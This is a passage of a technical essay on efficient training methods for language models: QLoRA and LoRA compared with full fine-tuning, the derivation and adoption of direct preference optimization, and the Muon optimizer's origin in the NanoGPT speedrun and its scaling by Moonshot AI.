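Dettmers and colleagues used QLoRA to turn LaMA into a family of chatbots called Guanaco, trained on about 9,000 conversations. The 65B version took 24 hours on one GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. Even an H100 at 40% utilisation would do only 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP in that time, about a 290th of the compute-poor line. They trained more than 1,000 models in all. If every one had used that much compute, the total would have been about 3.5 times the line, but most were much smaller, so the real total was probably below it.

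The headline result was that Guanaco-65B reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's performance. This figure is the ratio of the two chatbots' total scores on 80 prompts, with GPT-4 scoring each answer out of ten. The 95% confidence interval was 4.4 percentage points either way. GPT-4 also gave higher scores to whichever answer came first, and the figure is the average of 101.9% with Guanaco first and 96.7% with Guanaco second.

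The results were less favorable in head-to-head comparisons. The table shows Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 65% of the time.

| Judge | GPT-4 | Guanaco-65B | ChatGPT | Guanaco-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters, 80 prompts | 1176 | 1023 | 916 | 1010 |
| GPT-4, 80 prompts | 1348 | 1022 | 966 | 879 |
| GPT-4, 953 prompts | 1294 | 1008 | 1015 | 860 |

Guanaco-65B led ChatGPT on the 80 prompts but fell slightly behind on the larger set. Human raters thought the 7B model almost as good as the 65B, but GPT-4 rated the 7B far lower. GPT-4 also gave its own answers much higher marks than people did, and it agreed only weakly with the human majority on individual prompts. Dettmers and colleagues concluded that chatbot benchmarks of the time were not trustworthy. The tuning had made the model better at answering like a chatbot but hadn't added knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice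 test of knowledge, Guanaco-65B scored 62.2%, slightly below the 63.4% that LLaMA-65B scored before tuning.

The evidence that QLoRA matches full fine-tuning also comes from models much smaller than 65B. QLoRA matched it on models of up to 3 billion parameters, but on an 11-billion-parameter T5 model, QLoRA scored 60.9 and full fine-tuning 62.0. From 7B to 65B, QLoRA was compared only with 16-bit LoRA, and averaged 53.1% on MMLU to LoRA's 53.0%. Comparing it with full fine-tuning at 33B and 65B would have cost too much.

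### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

LoRA falls short mainly when there is a lot to learn. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested it on programming and mathematics, using either about 100,000 prompts and responses or about 20 billion tokens of further pre-training. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* reports that, in these tests on Llama-2-7B, adapters of rank 16 and 64 trailed full fine-tuning in both settings, and rank 256 closed the gap only with the prompts and responses. But LoRA does less damage to what a model already knows, as the survey *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) also reports.

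Thinking Machines Lab attributes the pattern to how much an adapter can store. Neural networks can store about two bits per parameter, and a typical text dataset contains about one bit of information per token. A rank-256 adapter on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 0.70 billion parameters, so it could memorise about 1.4 billion tokens. That is enough for most fine-tuning but much less than 20 billion tokens. This estimate is only a guide, because useful learning needs less capacity than memorising.

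In the company's experiments, ranks ranged from 1 to 512, and each setting got its own search for the best learning rate (the step size η). On two fine-tuning datasets, high-rank LoRA learned about as fast as full fine-tuning, while low-rank adapters kept up until they seemed to run out of capacity. But this depended on details that earlier users had often got wrong:

- LoRA needs adapters on every layer, especially the large layers between the attention steps. Dettmers and colleagues had already found that the original choice, query and value matrices only, could not match full fine-tuning on LLaMA-7B.
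- Its best learning rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning.
- Large batches hurt it more, and a higher rank doesn't help.

The first of these points shows a limit of the GPT-3 test. For simplicity, Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention weights, and their three tasks were too easy to reveal the drawback of doing so.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and gets a reward for correct answers, should need far less capacity. A single right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit, however long the answer. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each therefore provides at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters. In Thinking Machines Lab's tests, rank-1 adapters matched the peak accuracy of full fine-tuning, within the noise.

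Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, found otherwise. On a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, full fine-tuning averaged 44.9% on mathematics tests, rank-32 LoRA 42.5%, and rank-1 LoRA 40.5%, which was no better than before training. But they used the same learning rate for every method and tried none above 10^−5. If LoRA needs a rate ten times higher, the comparison was unfair to it. Rank 16 also beat rank 32 by 1.4 points, which suggests that much of the 2.4-point gap between full fine-tuning and rank 32 could be noise. The results justify caution about rank 1, but they don't overturn the finding that LoRA can match full fine-tuning.

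At the other extreme, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained a version of Qwen2.5 to 91% on grade-school mathematics by adjusting 13 parameters. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well, which fits the capacity argument. But Thinking Machines Lab had avoided Qwen2.5 in its main tests because the model's pre-training data already improves its mathematics, so adjusting the 13 parameters may have brought out a skill the model already had.

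### Wider access or a better frontier

Where LoRA matches full fine-tuning, its compute-equivalent gain is about 1.5, because it uses two-thirds of the operations. The gain applies only to fine-tuning, so LoRA does little to reduce the total cost of a frontier model. Its larger effect has been to let more people adapt and study large models. For example, Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide for users of an open-source training library, shows how to reproduce the Thinking Machines Lab results on smaller budgets.

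Dettmers and colleagues called QLoRA an "equalizing factor" between large corporations and small teams. This is a fair description for adapting models, but not for creating them. At six FLOP per parameter per token, 10^22 FLOP would pre-train a 65-billion-parameter model on only 26 billion tokens, whereas leading models train on tens of trillions. Small groups therefore depend on companies that release their weights. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026), for example, used LoRA and reinforcement learning to adapt Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model.

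Wider access to fine-tuning can still produce findings that frontier developers could use, even if they never use QLoRA itself. QLoRA made it practical to compare eight fine-tuning datasets across many model sizes, and training on 9,000 good conversations produced a better chatbot than training on 450,000 examples from a standard collection.

No clear public evidence shows that any frontier developer trains its main models with LoRA or QLoRA, though developers disclose too little about post-training to rule it out. They have less reason to use either method, since they have enough memory for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab predicts that LoRA could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose 5.3 million training attempts provided at most 5.3 million bits of reward. But the company's own reinforcement learning tests used models with only 8 billion parameters.

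## Direct preference optimization: a derivation that removed a training stage

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one answer as better. Developers previously trained a separate model to score answers, then used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores. DPO replaces these two stages with one that resembles ordinary fine-tuning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). All six authors were at Stanford University, and one also worked at the research institute CZ Biohub.

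LoRA and QLoRA had reduced the memory needed for fine-tuning. DPO made one kind of fine-tuning much simpler, and its new idea was a few lines of algebra.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The older procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model gives each possible answer y to a prompt x a probability, π(y|x), and reinforcement learning researchers call the model in training the policy. RLHF has four steps:

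1. Fine-tune a pre-trained model on good example answers. The result is the reference model, π_ref.
2. Sample two answers to each prompt from the reference model, and ask people which is better. Call the preferred answer y_w and the rejected one y_l.
3. Train a reward model, r(x, y), to score the preferred answers higher. It is often a copy of the reference model with a new last layer that outputs a single number.
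4. Train the policy with reinforcement learning to produce answers that score highly.

Step 3 relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of −log P over all the pairs.

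Step 4 looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over answers drawn from the policy, and β sets the size of the penalty on it. Without the penalty, the policy could move to unusual answers that the reward model scores wrongly, or keep repeating one high-scoring answer.

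A gradient can't pass from the score back through the choice of words, so developers usually trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO repeatedly samples answers from the policy, scores them, and raises the probability of those that did better than expected. This requires generating text throughout training and running several large networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and usually a fourth that predicts the score. Its results also depend heavily on its settings.

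### Deriving the loss

For a single prompt, maximising the objective in step 4 is the same as minimising the average, over answers drawn from π, of

log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β = log[π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β))]

The denominator is the reference model's probability for an answer, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. Over all possible answers these products don't sum to one, but dividing by their total, Z(x), turns them into a proper set of probabilities:

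Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise then becomes KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π\*.

The formula was already known, and Rafailov and colleagues cite versions of it going back to 2007. But it was hard to use because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible 100-token answers.

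The new step was to use the formula in reverse. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(β log(π\*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π\*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

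A GPU can compute every remaining term. Replacing π\* with the model in training, π_θ, and applying the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss for one pair:

L = −log σ(β[log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))])

Rafailov and colleagues also proved that this substitution loses nothing important. Every reward function corresponds to some policy, apart from an added amount that depends only on the prompt, and that amount changes neither the preferences the function predicts nor the best policy.

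The DPO proof covers only the end point of training, whereas FlashAttention is exact at every step. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the data includes enough comparisons of the relevant answers, and that training finds the optimum. Real training doesn't fully meet any of these assumptions, so researchers still had to test DPO on real models.

### The loss for one pair

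Suppose β = 0.1, and the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so both log ratios are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693.

After some training, the policy's log-probabilities are −38 for the preferred answer and −43 for the rejected one. The log ratios are now +2 and −5, so the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 5) = 0.7 and the loss is −log σ(0.7) = 0.403.

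A gradient step on the loss raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by β · σ(−margin). In the example, σ(−margin) falls from 0.5 to 0.33 as the policy learns the pair, so pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly have more influence. Rafailov and colleagues tried an earlier method that raises one probability and lowers the other without this weighting, and the model's summaries degenerated into the same word repeated over and over.

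### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks.

| Task | Model | Source of preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a film review with positive sentiment | GPT-2 large (0.8 billion parameters) | A sentiment classifier, six pairs for each of 25,000 prompts |
| Summarise a Reddit post (TL;DR) | GPT-J (6 billion) | People, in an earlier summarisation study |
| Answer a user's question | Pythia-2.8B | People, in Anthropic's 170,000 helpful-and-harmless dialogues |

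In the sentiment task, the classifier defines the true reward, so the group could measure each method's reward against its drift from the reference model. Across 22 training runs, DPO had the best trade-off between the two. It beat PPO even when PPO trained on the classifier's scores instead of a learned reward model. Since both methods have the same objective, this suggests that PPO was optimising it poorly.

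For the summaries, GPT-4 compared each model's output with a summary written by a person. DPO won 61% of the time and PPO 57%, each at its best sampling temperature (a setting for how random the output is). At high temperatures, PPO's win rate dropped much more than DPO's. Fine-tuning on the preferred summaries alone barely helped. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO 26%.

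People comparing summaries from DPO and PPO chose DPO's 58% of the time, in 272 responses. If those responses were independent, the 95% interval would be about 52% to 64%. GPT-4 chose DPO's summary 54% of the time when its prompt asked for a concise summary, but only 47% of the time with a simpler prompt. DPO's lead over PPO was therefore small enough that changing the wording of GPT-4's instructions could reverse it.

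The dialogue test is the weakest comparison with PPO. The researchers tried a publicly available PPO model but could not find settings at which it beat the untuned Pythia-2.8B. As a stand-in for PPO, they used "best of 128", which samples 128 answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. DPO did as well or better with a tiny fraction of the computation per answer, but this doesn't show that DPO beats a well-tuned PPO model.

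### A few GPU-hours and other people's data

According to the instructions for the group's reference code, *direct preference optimization*, the initial fine-tuning of the dialogue model takes about an hour and a half on four A100s, and DPO takes about two and three-quarter hours. At 40% utilisation, the two stages together use about 7.6 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 1/1,300 of the compute-poor line. Rafailov and colleagues don't state the project's total compute, but a hundred runs of this size would use less than a tenth of the line. A Stanford research centre provided part of the compute.

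Other organisations had already paid for the expensive steps of pre-training models and collecting human comparisons. The three pre-trained models were free to download, as was the fine-tuned GPT-J that the group used for summaries. Pre-training Pythia-2.8B on roughly 300 billion tokens took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, more than 600 times as much as the dialogue experiment. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had collected and released the comparisons.

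A small test of DPO was informative because the derivation predicted its outcome. If the algebra was right, DPO should match RLHF on any model. Models of a few billion parameters were enough to test this because they already write well enough for judges to tell better answers from worse ones. Establishing a scaling law, by contrast, requires measuring models of many sizes.

Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, used DPO to argue that universities could still do leading research on language models. In *Outstanding Research Without Massive Compute*, a newsletter piece from around the start of 2024, he wrote that "deep thinking with only modest computational resources can carry you far". He was right about how DPO was discovered. He was more cautious about the method's future, though he noted that the French company Mistral had already used it in its Mixtral model.

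### Zephyr, Llama 3 and Tulu 3

Nathan Lambert, who worked on two of the main open models trained with DPO, notes in *Life after DPO* (2024) that more than four months passed before the first notable models used the method. He explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people first had to find suitable data and surprisingly low learning rates.

Zephyr-7B was one of those first models. In *Zephyr* (2023), Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues at Hugging Face applied DPO to Mistral-7B, using preferences from GPT-4 instead of people. For each of 64,000 prompts, they paired the highest-scoring of four answers with one of the other three, chosen at random. Their runs typically took two to four hours on 16 A100s, or at most about 3 × 10^19 FLOP.

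On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of ten, Zephyr scored 7.34. Llama2-Chat-70B, which Meta had trained using RLHF with a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86, and Guanaco-65B scored 6.41. But Zephyr was much worse than the leading commercial models at mathematics and coding. GPT-4 had also supplied the preferences used to train Zephyr, so some of the gain on MT-Bench may come from learning to produce answers that GPT-4 rates highly.

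Meta then used DPO to train a frontier model, Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company also tried PPO but chose DPO because it needed less compute for large models and performed better. Meta set β to 0.1, the default in the Stanford code. It also found that DPO on short texts didn't harm the model's handling of long ones, provided the earlier fine-tuning had been good, which kept the compute for this stage low. The largest Llama 3 model had 405 billion parameters, nearly 70 times as many as the largest model in the Stanford tests. Other companies could run DPO at a similar scale with *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), an Nvidia toolkit that supports training on up to a thousand GPUs.

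*Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that DPO took 10 hours on eight H100s for its 8-billion-parameter model and 19 hours on 64 H100s for its 70-billion-parameter model. Assuming 40% utilisation, the larger run used about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a fifth of the compute-poor line. A small group could therefore test DPO at 70 billion parameters and stay under that line, though it would need 64 connected GPUs for most of a day.

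On these figures, DPO could also save a frontier developer very little of its total compute. Pre-training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 3,600 times as much as that DPO run. Even if PPO had used ten times as much compute as DPO, switching would have reduced the total by about 0.25%. The main benefit of DPO was that developers could avoid the difficulty of building and tuning an RLHF system.

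### Problems and fixes

DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, often from other models, which become less like the policy's own as the policy changes. PPO always trains on fresh answers from the current policy. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a case where this difference mattered. The developers used human-written refusals, which the model would have been very unlikely to produce, as the preferred answers to unsafe requests. The model began to refuse too often and forgot other skills. Refusals that the model had generated itself caused neither problem.

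One remedy is online DPO, which collects new pairs during training. For *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral sampled two answers at a time from the current policy and used a reward model to rank them. It found that this worked significantly better than DPO on a fixed dataset and was particularly useful against answers that never end. But online DPO brings back the reward model and the sampling that DPO had removed.

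The evidence doesn't all favour fresh answers. In *Lecture 6* of his course, Lambert describes later work suggesting that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than which models wrote the answers. The Allen Institute used this idea in Olmo 3. For example, a pair can contain one answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version.

Length causes a different problem, because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. Raising each token's log-probability by 0.05 adds 15 to the log ratio of a 300-token answer but only 5 to that of a 100-token one. Judges can also favour longer answers. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 chose longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. A model trained on such preferences may learn to write wordy answers.

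Length-normalised DPO divides each log ratio by the number of tokens. In early tests for Tulu 3, it was the only version that improved on the starting model overall. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) takes a cruder approach and drops from the training data any pair whose answers differ by more than 100 words.

DPO can also make the preferred answer less likely, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two log ratios. In the worked example, the policy's log-probabilities might instead have fallen to −43 for the preferred answer and −50 for the rejected one. The margin would be 0.1 × (−3 + 12) = 0.9 and the loss 0.341, lower than before, but the preferred answer would be about 20 times less likely than at the start. The lost probability goes to other answers, which nobody has compared and which may be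 worse. Lambert shows that the preferred answers' log-probability can fall in a real run with a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model. Meta added a term to the Llama 3 loss to counter this.

Researchers have proposed many other variants. Identity preference optimization aims for a fixed gap of 1/(2β) between the log ratios, so that training doesn't keep widening the gap on pairs the model has already learned. SimPO normalises for length and drops the reference model, which saves memory. Researchers are still proposing new variants, such as the method in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). Lambert argues that the choice of variant matters far less than the base model and the data.

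Researchers still disagree about whether DPO is as good as PPO at its best. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison, Wang and colleagues found that PPO did better than DPO on the same preference data, though improving the data helped more than changing the algorithm. Some of the same researchers later worked on Tulu 3, where length-normalised DPO did best overall in a comparison that included PPO. Meta had also preferred DPO. The results probably depend on how much each team tuned each method. That favours DPO when time is short, but a large company has the resources for the tuning.

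### Where developers use DPO now

Reports from 2025 and 2026 show that DPO is still common in open models, usually as one of several training stages. The first four entries in the table come from Lambert's lecture.

| Model | Date | Use of DPO |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 3 | July 2025 | On reasoning traces, after supervised fine-tuning |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | On reasoning traces, after supervised fine-tuning |
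| LFM2 | November 2025 | Length-normalised, before a final stage of reinforcement learning |
| Nemotron 3 | December 2025 | Combined with a second loss on a fixed dataset |
| Ministral 3 | January 2026 | Online, with a reward model |
| Index SLM | July 2026 | Standard DPO on more than 100,000 pairs |

Index SLM's developers used the same β of 0.1 and the same learning rate of 10^−6 as the Stanford group's defaults three years earlier.

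DPO now seems less important at the frontier. Lambert describes it as "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model". He suggests that most large developers have enough engineers to run methods with higher peak performance, and that DPO helps most when a model has learned from the outputs of many different teachers. Online reinforcement learning has become the main way to improve reasoning, where a program can often check the answer, so human preferences are not needed. It is unclear whether the leading closed developers still use DPO, so Llama 3 remains the clearest case of its use in a frontier model.

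## Muon: an optimizer from a small public contest, tested at scale by a company

Keller Jordan and a few collaborators developed the Muon optimizer in 2024 during the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes Kimi, then adapted Muon for much larger models.

Unlike DPO, a better optimizer speeds up pre-training. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) report in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that pre-training accounted for more than 95% of the cost of DeepSeek-V3. A compute-equivalent gain of only 1.1 would save about 9% of pre-training compute, so developers have good reason to want one. But they also have good reason to distrust claims of such gains. Jordan has complained that researchers keep claiming to beat AdamW, the standard optimizer, with new optimizers that nobody then uses.

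### The NanoGPT speedrun

Entrants use eight H100s to train a model until its loss is 3.28 or lower on held-out text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. They can change the architecture, optimizer, batch size (the number of tokens the model processes before each update) and code, but not the text. Results vary between runs, so a new record generally needs enough runs to show, at a significance level of 0.01, that the average loss meets the target. According to *Modded-NanoGPT*, the contest's code repository, the target comes from OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2. His model had 124 million parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens in 45 minutes.

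| Date | Training time | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Karpathy's baseline |
| June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | Better learning rate and position encoding |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | Faster attention code for long texts |
| January 2025 | 2.99 minutes | Several changes to attention and Muon |
| October 2025 | 2.35 minutes | NorMuon, a variant of Muon |
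| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | Many small changes |

By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records, and AI agents shared the credit for four of them, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In May 2026, three Yale students submitted a run of 81.2 seconds.

Most of the 31-fold speedup came from ideas that already existed. METR classified each record and found that techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted techniques 3.0 times, and new inventions 1.6 times (the three factors multiply). Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records.

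An attempt costs very little. Karpathy put the price of eight H100s at about $73 for 3.04 hours, or $24 an hour, in a January 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026). At that rate, the 24.9-minute run that introduced Muon would cost about $10, and an 81-second run about 54 cents. Compiling the code adds around seven minutes the first time. Assuming 40% utilisation, the Muon run used about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, so about 2,000 such runs would fit under the compute-poor line.

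Failed attempts add little to the cost. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, djdumpling (2026), one of the Yale students, describes trying about two dozen ideas, of which one worked and cut the record by 0.6 seconds. About a third failed after a single run, and most of the others got eight runs each. Running every idea eight times would take a little over four hours and cost about $100, excluding compilation.

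The contest favours methods that work quickly. The students tried several newer optimizers, including AdEMAMix and schedule-free Adam, and none helped. djdumpling explains that these methods keep slow-moving averages that need more than 1,500 steps to become useful, and a speedrun now lasts only about 1,450 steps. An optimizer could therefore fail in the speedrun and still work well for a frontier model, which trains for far longer.

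### How Muon differs from AdamW

AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter w: m, of its gradient, and v, of its squared gradient. Its update is

w ← w − η · m/(√v + ε) − ηλw

Dividing by √v makes the steps similar in size for parameters with large and small gradients, and ε prevents division by zero. The last term, called weight decay, pulls each parameter slightly towards zero. AdamW handles every parameter separately, even though most of them belong to a matrix.

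Muon updates each matrix as a whole. Any matrix M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain sets of perpendicular directions and Σ contains the singular values, which measure how strongly M acts along each direction. In a model with 1.1 billion parameters, *NorMuon* (2025) found that a few large singular values dominated both the averaged gradient and AdamW's updates. Such an update changes a layer mainly in a few directions. In a step called orthogonalisation, Muon keeps the directions but makes all the singular values roughly 1, which turns M into approximately UVᵀ. Jordan guesses that the weak directions matter for learning and that other optimizers neglect them.

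For each weight matrix W with gradient G, the method in outline is:

1. Add the new gradient to the running total: M ← μM + G, with μ = 0.95. This total is called the momentum.
2. Set X to M divided by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that no singular value is above 1.
3. Replace X with aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X, where a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. Do this five times.
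4. Update the weights: W ← W − ηX.

Step 3 is the Newton–Schulz iteration. It needs only matrix multiplication, which GPUs do very fast, whereas calculating U and V exactly would be too slow. If X = USVᵀ, then (XXᵀ)X = US³Vᵀ, so the iteration leaves the directions alone and changes each singular value s to

as + bs³ + cs⁵

Suppose M has singular values 8, 4 and 1. Step 2 divides by √(64 + 16 + 1) = 9, so the smallest value becomes 0.111. The first iteration turns it into 3.4445 × 0.111 − 4.7750 × 0.00137 + 2.0315 × 0.000017, or about 0.376.

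| Stage | First value | Second value | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original momentum | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| After division by 9 | 0.889 | 0.444 | 0.111 |
| After one iteration | 0.835 | 1.147 | 0.376 |
| After two | 0.920 | 0.778 | 1.057 |
| After five | 0.707 | 1.121 | 0.752 |

The iterations reduce the ratio of the largest value to the smallest from 8 to 1.6. More iterations with these coefficients wouldn't bring the values to exactly 1. Jordan's group chose the coefficients to raise small values as fast as possible, and found that the remaining error did no harm. Moonshot later tried ten iterations, which orthogonalised the matrix more accurately but didn't produce a better model.

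Muon replaces AdamW for only some of a model's parameters. Jordan writes in *Muon optimizer* that AdamW should still train the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors), the output layer, and any parameters that are single numbers or vectors. For the matrices it handles, Muon saves memory by storing one running average per parameter instead of AdamW's two.

### Earlier ideas and the first evidence

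Much of the mathematics came from an optimizer called Shampoo, which Vineet Gupta, Tomer Koren and Yoram Singer introduced in 2018. Shampoo multiplies the gradient on both sides by matrices built from past gradients. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse pointed out in 2024 that if Shampoo uses only the current gradient, its update becomes exactly UVᵀ. They also suggested using Newton–Schulz for Shampoo's calculations. Bernstein sent Jordan a draft, and Bernstein and Newhouse both became co-authors of Muon.

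Other researchers had orthogonalised gradients as early as 2015. A 2022 method by Mark Tuddenham and colleagues was similar to Muon, but it applied momentum after orthogonalising and performed worse than well-tuned ordinary momentum. Jordan's group applied momentum first, tuned the coefficients and made the iteration work in 16-bit arithmetic. The group made many of these choices by trial and error in an even smaller contest to train an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset, which takes 2.6 seconds on one A100 with Muon.

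Jordan puts the gain from switching from AdamW to Muon in the language contest at a factor of 1.35. He argues that a contest is better evidence than a typical paper, where AdamW may have been poorly tuned. In the contest, the baseline is the previous record, which other people have already tuned. Muon also takes slightly longer per step, so anyone who could make AdamW learn as much per token could set a new record by switching back. The next 12 records, set by seven different researchers, all kept Muon.

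This is a good argument about a model with 124 million parameters, but it does not extend to larger ones. Jordan's group also used Muon to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense after 10 hours on eight H100s. Training with AdamW took 13.3 hours to reach the same result. Jordan listed as open questions whether Muon would work for models with more than 20 billion parameters and whether it could run efficiently across a large cluster.

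### Moonshot's changes

Moonshot took up both questions a few months later in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025). All but one of the paper's many authors worked at the company. They found that Muon's advantage shrank as they trained larger models on more tokens. Some weights and layer outputs kept growing until 16-bit numbers could no longer represent them precisely.

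Their first change was to add AdamW's weight decay to Muon. They tested it by training a model with 800 million parameters on 100 billion tokens. The original Muon reduced the loss faster at first, but Muon with weight decay finished with a lower loss than either the original or AdamW.

The second change corrected the size of the updates. The squared entries of an orthogonalised update to an A × B matrix add up to the smaller of A and B. Dividing by the number of entries, AB, and taking the square root gives a typical entry of 1/√max(A, B). A matrix with a longest side of 16,384 therefore gets updates of about 0.008 per entry, while one with a longest side of 1,024 gets about 0.031. As a result, small matrices could change too fast and large ones too slowly. Liu and colleagues multiplied each update by 0.2√max(A, B), which brings a typical entry to 0.2 for any matrix shape. AdamW's updates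 are usually between 0.2 and 0.4, so developers could reuse learning rates and weight decay already tuned for AdamW.

Muon is also harder to spread over many GPUs. AdamW can update any piece of a matrix independently, but Newton–Schulz needs the whole matrix. In Moonshot's code, each GPU collects the pieces, calculates the full update, and keeps only the part it needs. Jordan had estimated that Muon would add only 0.5% to the arithmetic of a run like Llama 3.1-405B. *Dion* (2025), which proposes a rival optimizer, argues that this estimate assumes no GPU repeats another's work. Llama's training setup split each matrix across 1,024 GPUs, and Moonshot's code would repeat the same calculations on many of them. Better code could avoid some of the repetition, but it would require more communication between GPUs.

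In Moonshot's scaling experiments, Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with about 52% of the FLOP, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.9. The company then used Muon to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token, on 5.7 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per token for each parameter used, the run took about 10^23 FLOP, which would take eight H100s about a year.

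### Kimi K2 and other adopters

Moonshot ran into another problem while developing Kimi K2, its much larger model of 2025. During training with Muon, some attention scores grew extremely large. Softmax then gives nearly all the weight to a single token, and training can become unstable. Dividing the scores by √d doesn't prevent this, because the queries and keys keep growing.

Moonshot's solution, MuonClip, which chizkidd (2026) works through in a blog post, puts a ceiling, τ, on attention scores. After an update, the training code checks the largest score, s, in each attention head. If s is above τ, the code multiplies that head's query weights and key weights each by √(τ/s); otherwise, it leaves the head unchanged. A score is the product of a query and a key, so this brings the largest score back down to τ. For example, if s is four times τ, the code halves both sets of weights.

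In September 2025, Wen and colleagues wrote that developers had generally not adopted new optimizers for their main training runs, with Kimi K2 the notable exception. METR lists another, GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Both models date from 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose the optimizers behind their leading models, so it isn't publicly known whether any of the strongest models of 2026 were trained with Muon. Muon has become easy to try, because PyTorch now includes it, with Moonshot's scaling as an option.

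### How the gain changes with scale

The most careful independent comparison found a much smaller benefit than Moonshot did. Wen and colleagues at Stanford University tested AdamW and ten alternatives on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained each size on one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of data, which is about 20 tokens per parameter. For models of up to about 0.5 billion parameters, they adjusted each optimizer's settings one at a time, in several rounds, until no change helped.

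Tuning mattered as much as the choice of optimizer. Many earlier papers had copied their AdamW settings from GPT-3. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in those settings made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as many new optimizers claimed. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW.

The best optimizers, including Muon, all worked on whole matrices. Their advantage fell from about 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. With eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, two of the others, Kron and Soap, overtook Muon.

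At the smallest size, this is close to Jordan's figure of 1.35. The contest measured the gain correctly for its model, but testing a single model size couldn't show that the gain would shrink with scale. METR suggests that Muon's benefits may grow with scale, but the Stanford results suggest that they shrink. The remaining 1.1 may also be slightly too high, because Wen and colleagues counted tokens rather than time. They note that good code can keep the extra work per step below 10%, but an overhead close to that limit would cancel most of the gain.

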